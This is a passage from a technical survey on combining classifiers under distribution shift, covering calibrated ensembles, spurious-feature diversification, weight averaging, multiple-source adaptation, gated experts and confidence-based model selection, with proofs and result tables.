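The optimality result covers only the source distribution. For shifted data, Kumar and colleagues distinguish three conditions, which can be illustrated with a small example in which two labels are equally common. On source data, both models are calibrated and their outputs are independent given the label. The ERM model is always 90% confident there. The robust model is 95% confident on half the inputs (the clear ones) and 65% confident on the rest, so its accuracy is 80%. The ensemble's predictions match the robust model's on clear inputs and the ERM model's on unclear ones, so its accuracy is $(95+90)/2=92.5\%$.

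A spurious feature is *missing* when the test inputs lack it and the ERM model's scores drop to zero. For example, an ERM model that recognizes bears by the shaggy mane of the sloth bears in its training set might be tested on polar bears, which lack the mane. The ERM model then gives each label a probability of one half, so the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust model and reaches 80% accuracy.

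Features are *weakened* when both models' scores overstate the evidence by the same factor. If every score difference should be halved, odds of 9 to 1 are really 3 to 1. The ERM model is then right 75% of the time, the robust model 69.5% and the ensemble 78.2%. The ensemble stays ahead because overstating both models' evidence equally does not change which model to trust more on a given input.

A spurious feature is *reversed* when it points to the wrong label more often than to the right one. When this happens, the ERM model is still 90% confident but is right only 10% of the time. The ensemble makes the same predictions as the ERM model on the unclear inputs, so its accuracy is $(95+10)/2=52.5\%$.

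Kumar and colleagues assume that the members' outputs stay independent given the label and that the label proportions do not change. Under these assumptions, they prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either member on any mixture of missing and weakened features. They also prove that when a feature is reversed, the ensemble's accuracy lies between the two members' accuracies.

Subpopulation shifts often fall outside the favorable cases. The proof needs the core and spurious features to weaken equally, but in a subpopulation shift the core feature by definition keeps its relation to the label, and only the spurious one weakens. The background is also still visible in a test set that shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, and the ERM model is still confident. The table adds these two cases to the example (accuracy in percent).

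| Condition | ERM | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 90 | 80 | 92.5 |
| Spurious feature missing | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Both models' evidence halved | 75 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| Only the spurious feature weakened | 60 | 80 | 77.5 |
| Spurious feature visible but uninformative | 50 | 80 | 72.5 |
| Spurious feature reversed | 10 | 80 | 52.5 |

If the ERM model used only the background, its accuracy would equal the majority share $m$, and the ensemble's would be $(95+100m)/2$. The ensemble would then beat both members for $m$ between 65% and 95%. The robust model alone would be better below that range, and the ERM model alone would be better above it.

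### Measured results

The experiments cover 11 natural shifts (such as satellite data from a new continent and photographs in place of sketches) and three datasets with reversed features. For those three datasets, accuracy on shifted data means worst-group accuracy.

| | ERM | Robust | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, source data | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Natural shifts, shifted data | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
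| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.4 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 65.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.8 | 84.2 | 71.8 |

In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of a Christian identity are a spurious sign that a comment is not toxic.

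On the natural shifts, the ensemble matched or beat both members in 10 of 11 cases, but many of these shifts introduce kinds of input absent from the training data, such as new species of bear. The three datasets with reversed features are much closer to the problem of an unknown mix. On these, the ensemble is 4 to 12 points less accurate than the robust model on the worst group. On source data, it is 5.1 points more accurate than the robust model for CivilComments but slightly less accurate for Waterbirds (92.9% against 93.2%). The ERM model scores only 88.3% on the Waterbirds source data, far below what ERM reaches at the training mix, so the "source" images probably show each bird equally often on both backgrounds.

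Calibration raised the ensemble's average accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7% across all 14 datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.9% to 81.1% on Waterbirds but fell from 76.0% to 71.8% on CivilComments.

An alternative is to choose the members' weights that maximize accuracy on held-out source data. This gave 72.1% on average, worse than no tuning. Tuning gives more weight to whichever model is better on the source data. On CivilComments that is the ERM model, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 61.5%. On Waterbirds it is the robust model, and the tuned ensemble only matched that model's 88.1%.

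Part of the ensemble's advantage comes from combining any two models. On six of the natural shifts, Kumar and colleagues also tested a pair of robust models. An ensemble of one ERM model and one robust model beat the robust pair by 2.1 points on source data but by only 0.3 on shifted data (76.5% against 76.2%), so the ERM model helps mainly on the kind of data it was trained for.

The gains on shifted data are somewhat surprising because models calibrated on source data do not stay well calibrated after the shift. Average ECE rose from about 2% on source data to 11.3% for the ERM models and 6.8% for the robust ones. On satellite data from Africa, the robust model was 5 points more accurate than the ERM model but 6 points less confident. The ensemble still slightly outperformed both, since it compares the models on each input, and a model that is overconfident on average can still have low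 confidence on the inputs it gets wrong.

### Many spurious features can dilute one another

So far the ERM model has relied on one spurious feature. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging models that rely on many spurious features can help even if no single model is robust.

Their example has three classes. In training, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass. In the order dog, cow, camel, their scores are

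$$(0.4,\;0.6,\;0)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.4,\;0,\;0.6),\qquad\text{with average}\quad(0.4,\;0.3,\;0.3).$$

The first model predicts "cow" because of the grass and the second predicts "camel" because of the fur, so selecting either one would misclassify the image. Averaging them gives "dog", which is correct, because shape supports "dog" in both models while the spurious features support different wrong labels.

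The result depends on how spurious features change. Lin and colleagues assume that each spurious feature breaks independently with probability $p$, meaning that it takes a value at random from those of the three classes. It therefore indicates any particular wrong class with probability $p/3$.

Suppose each model uses two core features and three spurious ones, with no overlap, and every feature adds one point to the class it indicates. A single model's prediction is certainly wrong if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the true class ties at two points and the model is right half the time. This has probability $6(p/3)^3$. The accuracies are therefore

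$$\text{one model: }1-\frac{5p^3}{27},\qquad\text{average of two: }1-\frac{2p^5}{81}-\frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

At $p=0.9$ these are 86.5% and 97.3%, and simulations match them. (The main text of the paper gives $1-p^3/9$ for one model, which counts only the ties; its appendix has the correct formula.) The average does better because it can fail only when at least four of its six spurious features indicate the same wrong class. However, if one of the models has learned no core features, the average can do worse than the better model alone.

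To test the idea on trained networks, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which each handwritten digit comes with 32 colored patches. In training, the color of every patch matches the digit perfectly. At test time, each patch takes a random color with probability $p$. In a control version, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches are identical and so amount to one spurious feature. The networks differ only in their random starting points. Accuracy in percent was:

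| | $p$ | One network | Average of 2 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 spurious features | 0.7 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| 32 spurious features | 0.9 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| One spurious feature | 0.7 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| One spurious feature | 0.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

Averaging networks helps when there are 32 equally easy features, because each network learns a different subset. If there is only one feature, every network learns it, and averaging 16 networks works no better than using a single network. The two independently trained Waterbirds networks of Lee and colleagues probably failed together for the same reason.

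### Independent mistakes cancel and shared ones do not

The results of Lin and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of mistake. Define a model's *margin* on an input as its score for the true label minus its score for some wrong label. Suppose $n$ models have margins with the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two margins have correlation $\rho$. The margin of their average then has

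$$\text{mean }\mu\quad\text{and variance}\quad\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Bigr).$$

Averaging reduces the variance without changing the mean. If $\mu$ is positive and the models make different mistakes, the average is right more often than the individual models. If they make the same mistakes, $\rho$ is close to one and averaging barely reduces the variance. If $\mu$ is negative, adding models makes the average more likely to be wrong.

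Lin and colleagues assume that each spurious feature indicates the true class with probability $1-2p/3$ and a given wrong class with probability $p/3$. Each feature therefore adds $1-p$ to the margin on average, which is never negative. A broken feature is uninformative but does not systematically mislead. In the minority groups of Waterbirds, however, the background always indicates the wrong bird. The same failure occurs in the animal example if the dog is brown and stands on sand, because both models, and therefore their average, give "camel" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4.

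Averaging therefore suits problems where many separate spurious features fail at different times, as may happen with a large collection of photographs from varied places. It does not suit a problem with one dominant shortcut. It also does not protect against the worst mix, because Lin and colleagues measure accuracy averaged over random shifts, and some of those shifts break every feature in the same direction. The next section proves that fixed averages can fail even on mixtures of the sources the candidates were trained on.

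### Averaging weights instead of outputs

An output ensemble has to run every member on every input. Averaging the members' weights produces a single network that costs no more to run than one of them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i .$$

A "model soup" averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one network. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), its main advantage is greater robustness to distribution shift.

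Averaging weights requires members with the same architecture and, in practice, the same pretrained starting point. Lin and colleagues note that averaging two networks trained from different random starts often gives results close to random guessing. One reason is that hidden units can be reordered without changing a network's output, so units in the same position can compute different things in two networks. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model usually keep their hidden units aligned, and accuracy remains high along the straight line between their weights. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes soups as most useful when the members lie in a shared basin, a connected region of low loss. Its own method uses validation data to search near the average for better weights. If those data come only from the source, the search could favor the shortcut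 classifier, as the tuned ensembles of Kumar and colleagues did.

WiSE-FT, a widely used example, averages the weights of the image model CLIP with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The original CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the labels. Its accuracy averaged 58.1% over five altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and objects in unusual poses, compared with 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0% for the weight-averaged model. On ImageNet itself, the weight-averaged model was slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned copy (81.7% against 81.3%). Lin and colleagues found that it correctly classified many images that both original models had misclassified, as expected from the dog example.

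On shifted data, averaging weights can work better than averaging outputs. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that first selects features and then classifies them. Averaging weights doubles a shared feature's relative contribution in both steps, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one member uses. With output averaging, it counts twice as much. Weight averaging should therefore help when the members share mostly core features and hurt when they share a misleading background, which is a real risk with a robust classifier that still relies partly on the background. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a conjecture that large networks share more core than spurious features.

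Overconfidence is also a problem for weight averaging. On one of the altered ImageNet sets, the fine-tuned model was 37% accurate with a mean confidence above 70%. Temperature scaling helps little because it rescales only the final scores, while weight averaging mixes every layer. Lin and colleagues' method, BANG (balanced averaging), prevents overconfidence during fine-tuning by using label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower one such as 0.9, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. BANG raised average accuracy over the five sets from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet itself.

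Better balance accounts for only part of this 1.9-point gain, because Mixup also improved the fine-tuned model alone by 3.0 points. Without Mixup or label smoothing, Lin and colleagues reached 64.1% by giving the ordinary fine-tuned model a smaller share of the average. They chose that share separately on each test set, which inflates the result, so balance probably explains about half of the gain.

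How long the members train also matters. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) splits the error of merged language models into bias, variance and covariance, much like the margin formula above. Past a certain point, further training lowers the bias of the individual models but makes their plain average worse, as the models diverge and the covariance of their errors rises. Merging methods that discard small or conflicting weight changes degrade less.

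Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, measured how much of each model's specialist skill survives when weights are averaged. They fine-tuned a small model for multiple-choice decisions many times from one checkpoint. Averaging four runs of the same recipe changed accuracy by 0.3 points, within the margin of error. They then averaged four specialists, each trained with extra data for one skill, such as ignoring misleading instructions inserted into a text. The average kept 52% of the specialists' gains and lost no general accuracy. Adding up the specialists' full weight changes kept 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9 points. TIES, a method that keeps only the largest changes and drops those with conflicting signs, kept 64%.

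Output ensembles of the same specialists kept between 26% and 54% of the gains, so weight averaging roughly matched the best of them with a quarter of the compute or less. But one model trained on all the extra data together kept more than 100% of the gains, well ahead of every blend. The study covers a single base model and synthetic data, and replacing one specialist with a copy trained from another random seed changed the averaged model's result by up to 8 points. Khan and colleagues had also made ten predictions beforehand based on theories of merging, and seven of them failed.

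## Weighting each classifier by where its training data lie

Fixed averages can fail even when no spurious feature is involved and every candidate is perfect on the kind of data it was trained on. *Multiple-source adaptation* is the problem of combining candidates that each have their own training distribution, called a *source*, when the test data are a mixture of the sources in unknown proportions. The candidates are called predictors below because some output a number instead of a label. The standard solution gives each predictor more weight on inputs that are common in its source. It needs no test data beyond the current input, and under certain assumptions it guarantees a low loss on every mixture.

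### Two perfect predictors and no good average

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, give an example with only two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$. The first source contains only $a$, always with label 0, and the second contains only $b$, always with label 1. The first predictor outputs 0 for every input and the second outputs 1, so each is perfect on its own source. A fixed average with weight $\alpha$ on the first predictor outputs $1-\alpha$ for both inputs. On the half-and-half mixture, its squared loss is

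$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2+\tfrac12\alpha^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14 .$$

A similar result holds for cross-entropy loss. With $p$ sources built in the same way, a fixed average of the predictors gives the true label on source $k$ a probability of $w_k$, the weight on that source's predictor, so the average's loss on source $k$ is $-\log w_k$. The weights sum to one, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/p$, and the loss on the corresponding source is at least $\log p$.

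The same holds for plain accuracy. The average outputs the same number for $a$ and $b$, so any cut-off gives both the same label, which is right on exactly half of the mixture. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, also point to cases where every fixed average has a classification error of one half even though each predictor makes no error on its own source. If all the test data come from the source that the average gets wrong, its accuracy is zero.

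Calibration does not help, because both predictors are always certain and always right on their own sources, so they are already perfectly calibrated there. A fixed average does not account for the absence of $b$ from the first predictor's training data.

### Weights that depend on the input

Let $D_k(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in source $k$, and let $h_k$ be the predictor for that source. The *distribution-weighted combination* is

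$$h_z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{z_k D_k(x)}{\sum_{j} z_j D_j(x)}\;h_k(x),$$

where the numbers $z_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. (In this section $z$ is a list of weights, not the spurious attribute.) In the two-point example, $b$ never occurs in the first source, so the second predictor gets all the weight there, and the first gets all the weight at $a$. The combination is then perfect on every mixture, for any positive $z_1$ and $z_2$.

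When sources overlap, the choice of $z$ matters. Suppose a scan is three times as common in hospital A's data as in hospital B's. With equal $z$, A's model gets 75% of the weight on that scan. With $z=(0.2,\,0.8)$, it gets $0.6/(0.6+0.8)$, or 43%. If $z$ equals the true proportions of the test mixture, each weight is the probability that the scan came from that hospital. If the two sources are identical, the combination is a weighted average with the same weights for every input.

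Hoffman and colleagues also add a small uniform term of size $\eta$ to the numerators and the denominator, so that the denominator is never zero. The formulas here omit it.

### Why one choice of z works for every mixture

Suppose each predictor has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ on its own source, and let $D_\beta=\sum_k\beta_kD_k$ be the test mixture. The theorem requires a bounded, continuous loss that is convex in the prediction, and it requires $p(y\mid x)$ to be the same in every source. Then for any margin $\delta>0$, however small, there is a single $z$ for which

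$$\mathcal L(D_\beta,h_z)\;\le\;\epsilon+\delta\qquad\text{for every mixture }\beta .$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the test mixture happens to have the proportions $z$. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the weighted average at $x$ is at most the weighted average of the predictors' losses at $x$. The denominator of the weights is exactly the probability of $x$ in this mixture, so it cancels when we sum over inputs. What remains is $\sum_k z_k\,\mathcal L(D_k,h_k)$, which is at most $\epsilon$.
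2. The next step is to find a $z$ for which no source has a loss noticeably above this average. Write $L_k(z)$ for the loss of $h_z$ on source $k$, take a small $\eta'>0$, and consider the map that replaces each $z_k$ by
$$\frac{z_kL_k(z)+\eta'/p}{\sum_j z_jL_j(z)+\eta'} .$$
Apart from the small terms, it raises the weight of sources with above-average loss and lowers the others. The map is continuous and its output is again a list of weights, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one $z$ unchanged. At that $z$, dividing by $z_k$ gives $L_k(z)=\sum_j z_jL_j(z)+\eta'-\eta'/(pz_k)$, so no source's loss exceeds the average by more than $\eta'$.
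3. The loss on any mixture is an average of the losses on the sources. It therefore cannot exceed the largest of them, which the first two steps bound by $\epsilon$ plus terms that we can make as small as we like.

Hoffman and colleagues describe the loss as essentially the same on every source, but their proof only bounds the losses from above. If the sources barely overlap, $z$ has almost no effect, and the loss on each source is roughly that of its own predictor.

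The theorem can also bound classification error, even though it is not a convex loss. With labels 0 and 1, the absolute loss $|h_z(x)-y|$ is the probability of an error if we pick one predictor at random, using the weights as probabilities, and give its answer. The error rate of this random choice is therefore at most $\epsilon+\delta$, where $\epsilon$ is now the highest error rate of any predictor on its own source. Rounding $h_z(x)$ to the nearer label instead at most doubles the bound, because the rounded answer is wrong only where the absolute loss is at least one half.

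The theorem bounds loss rather than regret, and the bound is set by the predictor for the hardest source. If that predictor has a loss of 0.5 on its source and the others have 0.01 on theirs, the bound is about 0.5 on every mixture, including those that contain very little of the hard source.

### Computing z

Mansour and colleagues proved that a suitable $z$ exists but did not provide a way to compute it. As Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, point out, their experiments used the true proportions of the test mixture, which a user would not know. The later work instead solves

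$$\min_{z,\gamma}\ \gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L(D_k,h_z)-\mathcal L(D_z,h_z)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every source }k .$$

Here $D_z$ is the mixture with proportions $z$, so $\gamma$ is the most by which the loss on any source exceeds the average. The left-hand side is not convex in $z$, but for squared and cross-entropy loss, Hoffman and colleagues write it as $u_k(z)-v_k(z)$, the difference of two convex functions. *Difference-of-convex programming* starts from an arbitrary $z$ and replaces each $v_k$ with its tangent there, which makes the problem convex and easy to solve. It then repeats this step at the solution. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so each simplified constraint is at least as strict as the original and $\gamma$ never increases between rounds.

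The procedure may stop at a local optimum, but this is easy to detect. $\gamma$ cannot be negative, because an average cannot exceed all of its parts, and the theorem guarantees that some $z$ brings $\gamma$ close to zero. A final $\gamma$ near zero therefore means that the search has succeeded. Estimating the losses requires only a little labeled source data. For digit recognition, Hoffman and colleagues used 200 labeled images per source, and the optimization took seconds on one processor.

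### Results on digits, objects and reviews

The digit experiment combines three networks, trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on two collections of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS). The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages over seven test sets: each source alone, each pair pooled and all three pooled.

| | SVHN | MNIST | USPS | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
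| Network trained on SVHN | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 78.8 |
| Network trained on MNIST | 15.7 | 99.2 | 79.7 | 55.8 |
| Network trained on USPS | 16.7 | 62.3 | 96.6 | 46.9 |
| Uniform average | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 84.0 |
| Distribution-weighted | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| One network trained on all three | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 94.6 |

Accuracy on a mixture is the average of the accuracies on its sources, weighted by their shares, so the lowest accuracy on any mixture of the three sources is the lowest value in the first three columns. That is 91.4% for the distribution-weighted combination and 75.7% for the uniform average. The distribution-weighted combination is at most one point less accurate on each source than the network trained on that source, and it matches a network trained on all the data together.

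The Office dataset contains photographs of office objects in 31 categories, taken from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Weighting the classifiers gave a mean accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 81.6% for uniform averaging and 83.6% for joint training. Nearly all of the gain over uniform averaging came on test sets that include the Amazon images, and accuracy on those images alone rose from 69.7% to 75.2%. On webcam and SLR images, weighting and uniform averaging were within one percentage point of each other. The networks trained on those two sources each classify about 90% of the other's images correctly, so a uniform average already includes two good predictors for them.

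The third task was to predict the ratings in reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. On all four categories together, the mean squared error was 1.61 for the distribution-weighted combination and 1.74 for the uniform average. Kernel mean matching, which trains a new predictor for every test set using that set's unlabeled inputs, had an error of 1.82. The distribution-weighted combination used no test inputs to set its weights.

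These cases are favorable because the source is usually clear from the input. A color photograph of a house number looks very different from a gray scan of a handwritten digit, so even a rough estimate of $D_k(x)$ is enough to identify the right predictor.

### The cost of knowing each source

The method requires a predictor and an estimate of $D_k(x)$ for every source. For images, Hoffman and colleagues estimated $D_k(x)$ from network features with a kernel method that places a small bell curve around each training example. For reviews, they used a language model based on pairs of adjacent words. Accurate density estimates generally need a lot of data, especially when inputs have many dimensions.

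Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, avoid density estimates by training a classifier to tell which source an input came from. Let $Q(k\mid x)$ be the probability it gives to source $k$. If every source supplies equally many examples, Bayes' rule gives $D_k(x)=p\,Q(k\mid x)\,D(x)$, where $D$ is the pooled distribution. The factor $p\,D(x)$ is the same for every source and cancels, so the weights become

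$$\frac{z_k\,Q(k\mid x)}{\sum_j z_j\,Q(j\mid x)} .$$

The combination keeps the same form of guarantee, and the source classifier needs only unlabeled source data for training. In experiments, the combination outperformed the density-based version and needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy.

Blending also requires running every predictor on every input. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025) gives a method that selects one model per input and still has a guarantee for any mixture. An earlier workshop version, *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), bounds the regret on a new domain by a weighted average of the best regrets on the sources, plus a term that shrinks as the source data grow.

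Real test data are rarely an exact mixture of the sources. Mansour and colleagues extend the theorem to other test distributions, with a bound that grows with the distance between the test distribution and the nearest mixture. In its simplest form, if no input is more than $c$ times as common in the test data as in some mixture of the sources, the bound on the loss rises from $\epsilon+\delta$ to $c\,(\epsilon+\delta)$. A new camera or scanner may produce inputs that no source contains, in which case $c$ is infinite and the theorem no longer limits the loss.

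### Why subpopulations make poor sources

This theory assumes that every source has the same $p(y\mid x)$, which is the main obstacle to using it for subpopulation shift. If the assumption holds, the best prediction for an image does not depend on the test mix, so a single rule can be best on every mix. Spurious features violate the assumption by definition, because their relation to the label changes. For instance, the blurred bird on water was a waterbird with probability 86% at the training mix and 25% at an even mix.

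Using the four Waterbirds groups as sources restores the assumption that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in every source only if no image is ambiguous. Every image in a group has the same label, so for an ambiguous image, $p(y\mid x)$ is 100% "waterbird" in one group and 0% in another. If no image is ambiguous, however, estimating how common an image is among waterbirds on land requires recognizing a waterbird. Computing the weights would then mean solving the original classification problem, with only 56 training images for that group.

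Using the background as the source avoids both difficulties. An image shows either water or land, so its source is obvious, and the two sources cannot have different values of $p(y\mid x)$ for the same image. But mixing these sources changes only the ratio of water to land photographs. The share of landbirds among the water photographs stays as it was in training, so the mixtures don't include the shift that harms a shortcut classifier.

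A third choice would pair an ERM model with the ordinary training set and a robust model with a balanced one. But $p(y\mid x)$ differs between these two sources, as the blurred bird example shows. Their mixtures also include only majority shares between 50% and 95%, so the guarantee would not cover a test set made up mostly of minority groups.

Hoffman and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that does not assume a shared $p(y\mid x)$. In it, the weight on predictor $k$'s probability for label $y$ is proportional to $z_kD_k(x,y)$, so the weights depend on the label as well as the input. For example, one source may contain only waterbirds and another only landbirds, each with a predictor that always gives its own source's label a probability of one. Only the first source has any weight for the label "waterbird", so the combination gives "waterbird" a probability of one. It gives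 "landbird" a probability of one for the same reason. Its loss on the true label is zero on every mixture, as the theorem guarantees, but its output is the same for every image, so it is useless for telling waterbirds from landbirds.

Scaling the two probabilities to sum to one turns both into one half, with a loss of $\log 2$. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that, without a shared $p(y\mid x)$, the loss of the rescaled combination can be as high as $\log p$, the same lower bound as for fixed averages. For such cases they recommend returning to weights based on $D_k(x)$ alone. The bound for these weights worsens as the test data's $p(y\mid x)$ moves away from that of each source. It becomes infinite if a label that an input can have in the test data has zero probability for that input under a source, as happens with ambiguous images when each group is a source.

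### The gate as a game against the worst mixture

A rule that sets the predictors' weights for each input is often called a *gate*. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, train one by casting the problem as a game. Their work concerns generative models, which assign probabilities to whole texts, and not classifiers. Each of $p$ frozen expert models $\pi_k$ approximates the distribution $P_k$ of one dataset, with an error $\epsilon_k$ measured by the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gate combines them into $\pi_g(x)=\sum_k g(x,k)\,\pi_k(x)$ and tries to minimize the error on the mixture $P_\beta$ that an adversary picks:

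$$\min_g\ \max_\beta\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_\beta\,\|\,\pi_g\bigr).$$

During training, the adversary repeatedly shifts weight to the dataset with the highest loss, and the gate adjusts to reduce the weighted loss. A penalty keeps the total probability of all texts at one. With fixed weights $w_k$ and datasets that do not overlap, the error on dataset $k$ is $\epsilon_k-\log w_k$. Because the weights sum to one, the largest error is at least $\log\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}$. For perfect experts this bound is $\log p$, the same limit that Hoffman and colleagues found for classifiers.

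Cortes and colleagues' theorem does not establish that an input-dependent gate overcomes this limit, although they present it as the way to do so. For datasets that do not overlap, their bound on the robust gate's error is $\log\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}-H(\beta)$, where $H(\beta)$ is the entropy of the mixture. This bound is good when the datasets are evenly mixed, but if all the test texts come from one dataset, $H(\beta)$ is zero and the bound equals the limit for fixed weights.

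With perfect experts, no gate can do better. A generative model must divide a total probability of one between the two datasets, so it cannot give each dataset a total probability of one. An even split adds $\log 2$ to the loss on each dataset, and favoring one raises the loss on the other. A classifier avoids this added loss because it receives the input and only has to predict the label, so the two-point example has a perfect solution.

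The penalty is also less serious than it sounds, because it applies to a whole text, not to each word. Combining the experts' probabilities for whole texts with fixed weights still lets their weights change from word to word. By Bayes' rule, the weight of expert $k$ in predicting the next word is proportional to $w_k$ times the probability it gave to the text so far. This has the same form as the distribution-weighted combination.

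The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Cortes and colleagues used a gate of 2.5 million parameters to combine three experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each, trained on Wikipedia, program code and educational web pages. The loss per token (a word or part of a word) was 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a single model of 4.9 billion parameters trained on all the data. In a synthetic test, one dataset contained sequences counting upward and the other sequences counting downward. The gate beat even models trained on the exact test mixture when each dataset made up between 30% and 70% of it, but lost to them when nearly all the data came from one dataset.

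### When only some mixtures are plausible

Protecting against every mixture is wasteful if some will never occur, so Cortes and colleagues also consider an adversary restricted to a convex set of plausible mixtures. The best achievable worst-case error over this smaller set is never higher than over all mixtures. Training needs only one small change, which is to move the adversary's choice back to the nearest allowed mixture after each step.

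In their example, one expert has an error of 0.01 and another has an error of 0.5. They estimate that a gate that must handle every mixture can guarantee an error no lower than about 0.5. If the second dataset never makes up more than 5% of the test data, even fixed weights of 0.95 and 0.05 keep the error to about 0.06. When all the test data come from the first dataset, the error is at most $0.01-\log 0.95\approx0.061$. When 5% come from the second, it is at most $0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.5\approx0.035$. In between, it cannot exceed the larger of these two bounds, because the divergence is convex in the mixture.

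A set drawn slightly too small still gives some protection. If the error changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the proportions change, the error on a mixture at distance $d$ from the set exceeds the guaranteed error by at most $Ld$. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the proportions, so if one subpopulation grows from 5% to 7% and the others shrink to compensate, the distance is 0.04.

The same idea applies to choosing a classifier, and the mathematics is much simpler. Accuracy is linear in the majority share, so a classifier's accuracy over a range of shares is lowest at one end of the range. For the two Waterbirds classifiers compared earlier, if the majority share is between 60% and 95%, the lowest accuracy is 89.4% for ERM and 91.4% for the robust model. If the share is between 80% and 95%, the lowest accuracies are 93.7% and 92.8%, so ERM becomes the safer choice. The range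 might come from past deployments or from an estimate of the mix based on unlabeled test inputs.

### Training a single model for the worst mixture

Group DRO solves much the same minimax problem, but it adjusts all the weights of one network instead of a gate over frozen predictors. This produces a single classifier that takes little compute to run and can learn features that no existing candidate uses. However, it requires collecting all the training data in one place, with group labels, and retraining the network. Combining frozen predictors is attractive when, for instance, hospitals cannot share patient records or the original training data no longer exist.

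*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) applies robust training within a single network by giving more training weight to the subnetworks with the highest losses. This raised a 10-billion-parameter language model's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%.

When running several experts is too slow, Cortes and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, training a single model on the mixture that the adversary settles on, instead of guessing how much of each dataset to include. They expect separate experts to do better on tasks that interfere with each other, such as translating English into French and into German. They expect a single model to do better when the combined data contain something new, such as texts comparing cats with dogs, which neither a cat expert nor a dog expert can imitate.

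Their theoretical case against a single model is weaker. It rests on an identity in which a model's average error over the datasets equals its error on the mixture plus a term for how different the datasets are. That term applies to any single probability distribution over texts, including the gated model. The gate's measured advantage must therefore come from how well each model trains in practice. In the digit experiment, where interference was evidently mild, joint training and the distribution-weighted combination differed by only 0.1 points.

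For groups defined by a label and a spurious attribute, group DRO has the further advantage of not needing a shared $p(y\mid x)$. It needs only the distribution of inputs within each group to stay the same, which holds by definition under subpopulation shift.

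## Selecting by confidence, for single inputs and for clusters

The distribution-weighted combination needs an estimate of where each candidate's training data lie. COSMOS (confidence-based model selection), from Chen and colleagues, uses only the candidates' outputs, so it needs no group labels, labeled target data or access to the candidates' weights. It gives each input to the candidate that is most confident about it, or to the one that is most confident on average about a cluster of similar inputs. Both versions run every candidate on every input, and the cluster version also needs a batch of test inputs.

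### The steps of COSMOS

1. Match the candidates' calibration. For each candidate, try temperatures from 0.25 to 15 in steps of 0.25 on held-out source data, and record the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) it can reach. The candidate whose lowest ECE is the worst of the pool keeps its best temperature. Every other candidate gets the temperature that brings its ECE closest to that same value.
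2. Run every candidate on every test input and record its confidence, the largest of its temperature-scaled probabilities.
3. Divide the $n$ test inputs into $n/50$ clusters with K-means, which alternates between assigning each input to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the mean of its inputs. Clusters therefore hold 50 inputs on average, though their sizes vary.
4. For each cluster $C$, use the candidate with the highest average confidence on all of its inputs:

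$$k^*(C)=\arg\max_k\ \frac1{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\max_y\,p_k(y\mid x).$$

K-means needs a space in which similar inputs lie close together. Chen and colleagues' algorithm and appendix describe clustering embeddings, the internal features of a pretrained network, although they mention clustering "logits" (raw scores) at one point. They use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for images and the language model BERT for text.

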